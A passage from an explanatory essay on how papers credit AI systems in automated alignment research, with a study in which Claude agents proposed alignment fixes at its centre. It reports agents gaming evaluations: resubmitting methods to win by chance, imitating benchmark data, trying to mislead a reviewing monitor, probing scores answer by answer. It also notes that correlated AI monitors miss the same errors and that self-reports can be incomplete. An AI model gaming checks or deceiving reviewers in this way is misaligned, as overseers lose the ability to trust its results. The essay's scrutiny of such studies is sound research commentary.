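| Responsibility for the whole paper | Chen, Wen and Kirchner | **Inferred** from the byline |

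The two unknown checks matter most. The mini-papers are meant to let a person understand and potentially verify each method, but the paper does not report that anyone read the ten winning programs. Wen and colleagues give slightly more detail about the April study, saying that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. In either case, one more sentence could state what people checked.

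The authors could correct most of the inferred lines in a few minutes. Until they do, nobody should copy the individual roles into a database, particularly the supervision role, which was inferred only from a custom about author order. A published version could print the human roles and checks in the paper and put the longer AI table in an appendix.

### One model in several roles

Claude Opus 4.8 had three roles in the August study. It contributed to the research by proposing methods, and it was an instrument when it checked the code as a monitor. In the separate experiment, an early version was the subject, because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve that version's behaviour. The monitor and the early version were at different stages of training, so the statement should specify the version as well as the role.

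The roles are even harder to separate when a system helps write the paper about itself. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) describe a writing system for applied scientists, which they also used to draft the article. They disclose this and list the tasks the system performed, so readers can treat the article as a sample of its output. They also say that "the manuscript owner" approved everything, but they do not specify in their declaration which of the three authors that is.

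Kirgis and colleagues mostly keep the roles apart by describing the agents they tested in the main text and their own AI helpers in the disclosure. The exception is their AI-assisted analysis of the agents' logs, most of which came from Claude. Readers might trust the analysis more if they knew that a different company's model had assisted with it, but Kirgis and colleagues do not disclose whose model they used.

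### When a laboratory credits its own product

Anthropic makes Claude, employs at least one of the authors and ran the fellowship programme in which they did the August study. A success for Claude is also good publicity for the company, so there is reason to compare the company's account with the paper. These interests do not make the results wrong, and anyone can inspect the code and benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues have released.

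| Topic | Anthropic's summary | The paper |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" | Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods; the check rules out only a collapse |
| People and agents on deception | A chart shows 85% of the gap closed by agents and 20% by people | The agents' result is the best of many attempts, while people could not revise theirs |
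| Training the early Opus 4.8 | About 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's own procedure | Far less data than published procedures, but only ten failures measured |

The chart is the most misleading of the three. Its 20% is the average for one proposal from each of six researchers, while its 85% is the average of the agents' final results after long searches. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller difference. Anthropic does add in the summary that the comparison isn't direct.

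The study appears on Anthropic's research blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The paper is the better starting point for someone who wants to know what Claude contributed.

A company can also leave its model's contribution out of its technical documentation. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI does not mention this in the 81-page system card, where it describes the models and their safety tests.

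A sentence on interests would help readers allow for these incentives. Yamada and colleagues disclose that several of them work for or advise Sakana AI, and that Jeff Clune, the principal investigator, receives no pay from it. Researchers' existing views can also be a source of bias. Kirgis and colleagues warn that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which might make them readier to see agents fail.

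### Checks that share a model's errors

Claude models proposed the methods in the August study, approved them, tested the results in Petri and looked for cheating. Like the two agents that checked Wilke's steel bracket, they may miss the same errors. If two monitors each miss 10% of the methods that break a rule, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same methods.

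Some of the study's safeguards do not depend on Claude's judgement. Other researchers designed most of the benchmarks, fixed rules score some of them, and file permissions kept the agents from reading the hidden test data. Petri depends more on Claude's judgement, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and judged them. If Claude models share a mistaken standard for honest answers, a method that trains small models to meet that standard could score well.

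The cheating figures have a similar weakness, since they include only what one Claude model caught another doing. Claude found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposals, or 2.4%, but the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. None of the 39 proposals became a reported method. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap.

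People can also miss things. In the April study, none of the authors had predicted the agents' tricks. One trick was to work out the correct answer by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

A statement can help by naming the model used for each check and noting whether any check relied on a person or on another company's model. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be specific to Claude.

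There is also evidence that a model's account of its own safety work can be incomplete, which is another reason to rely on the logs.

### Judging how far safety research is automated

Readers may use statements like these to judge how much of alignment research AI can already do. Their conclusions could affect how many people a laboratory hires for safety work, or how much a government relies on a company's promise that its models will help make later models safe. An ordinary contribution statement is not designed for this and could easily mislead them.

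In the August study, agents proposed 1,601 methods and people proposed 30, so AI accounts for 98% of the proposals. This doesn't mean that the research was 98% automated, because the count leaves out choosing the failures and benchmarks, designing the checks and building the system, all of which happened before the first agent started. The count also rises whenever the agents run for longer, even if the extra proposals are worthless.

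The kind of task matters more than the number of proposals. Kirgis and colleagues used the same model as the August study, Claude Opus 4.8, but got a very different result. In the August study, people had already defined success and a program could measure it. The agents in the Kirgis study had no fixed score to improve and had to decide for themselves what would answer the question. They gave up promising ideas after small tests, responded to criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Both studies could truthfully report that AI designed and ran experiments, so that description would not distinguish them.

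Two case studies can't establish what agents are unable to do, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Chen and colleagues say that the August results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Much of alignment research is hard to supervise.

A method that does well on a benchmark may also make little difference in practice. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the April agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect this was partly because their trial was limited.

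Authors of automated alignment studies could therefore add a short description of the task to their statement. For the August study, it might read:

> People chose which failures to study, wrote the rules and defined the score used to judge solutions. The agents' task was to raise that score.

The last sentence is inferred from the agents' instructions. It probably helps readers judge how automated the research was more than any of the fourteen roles does.
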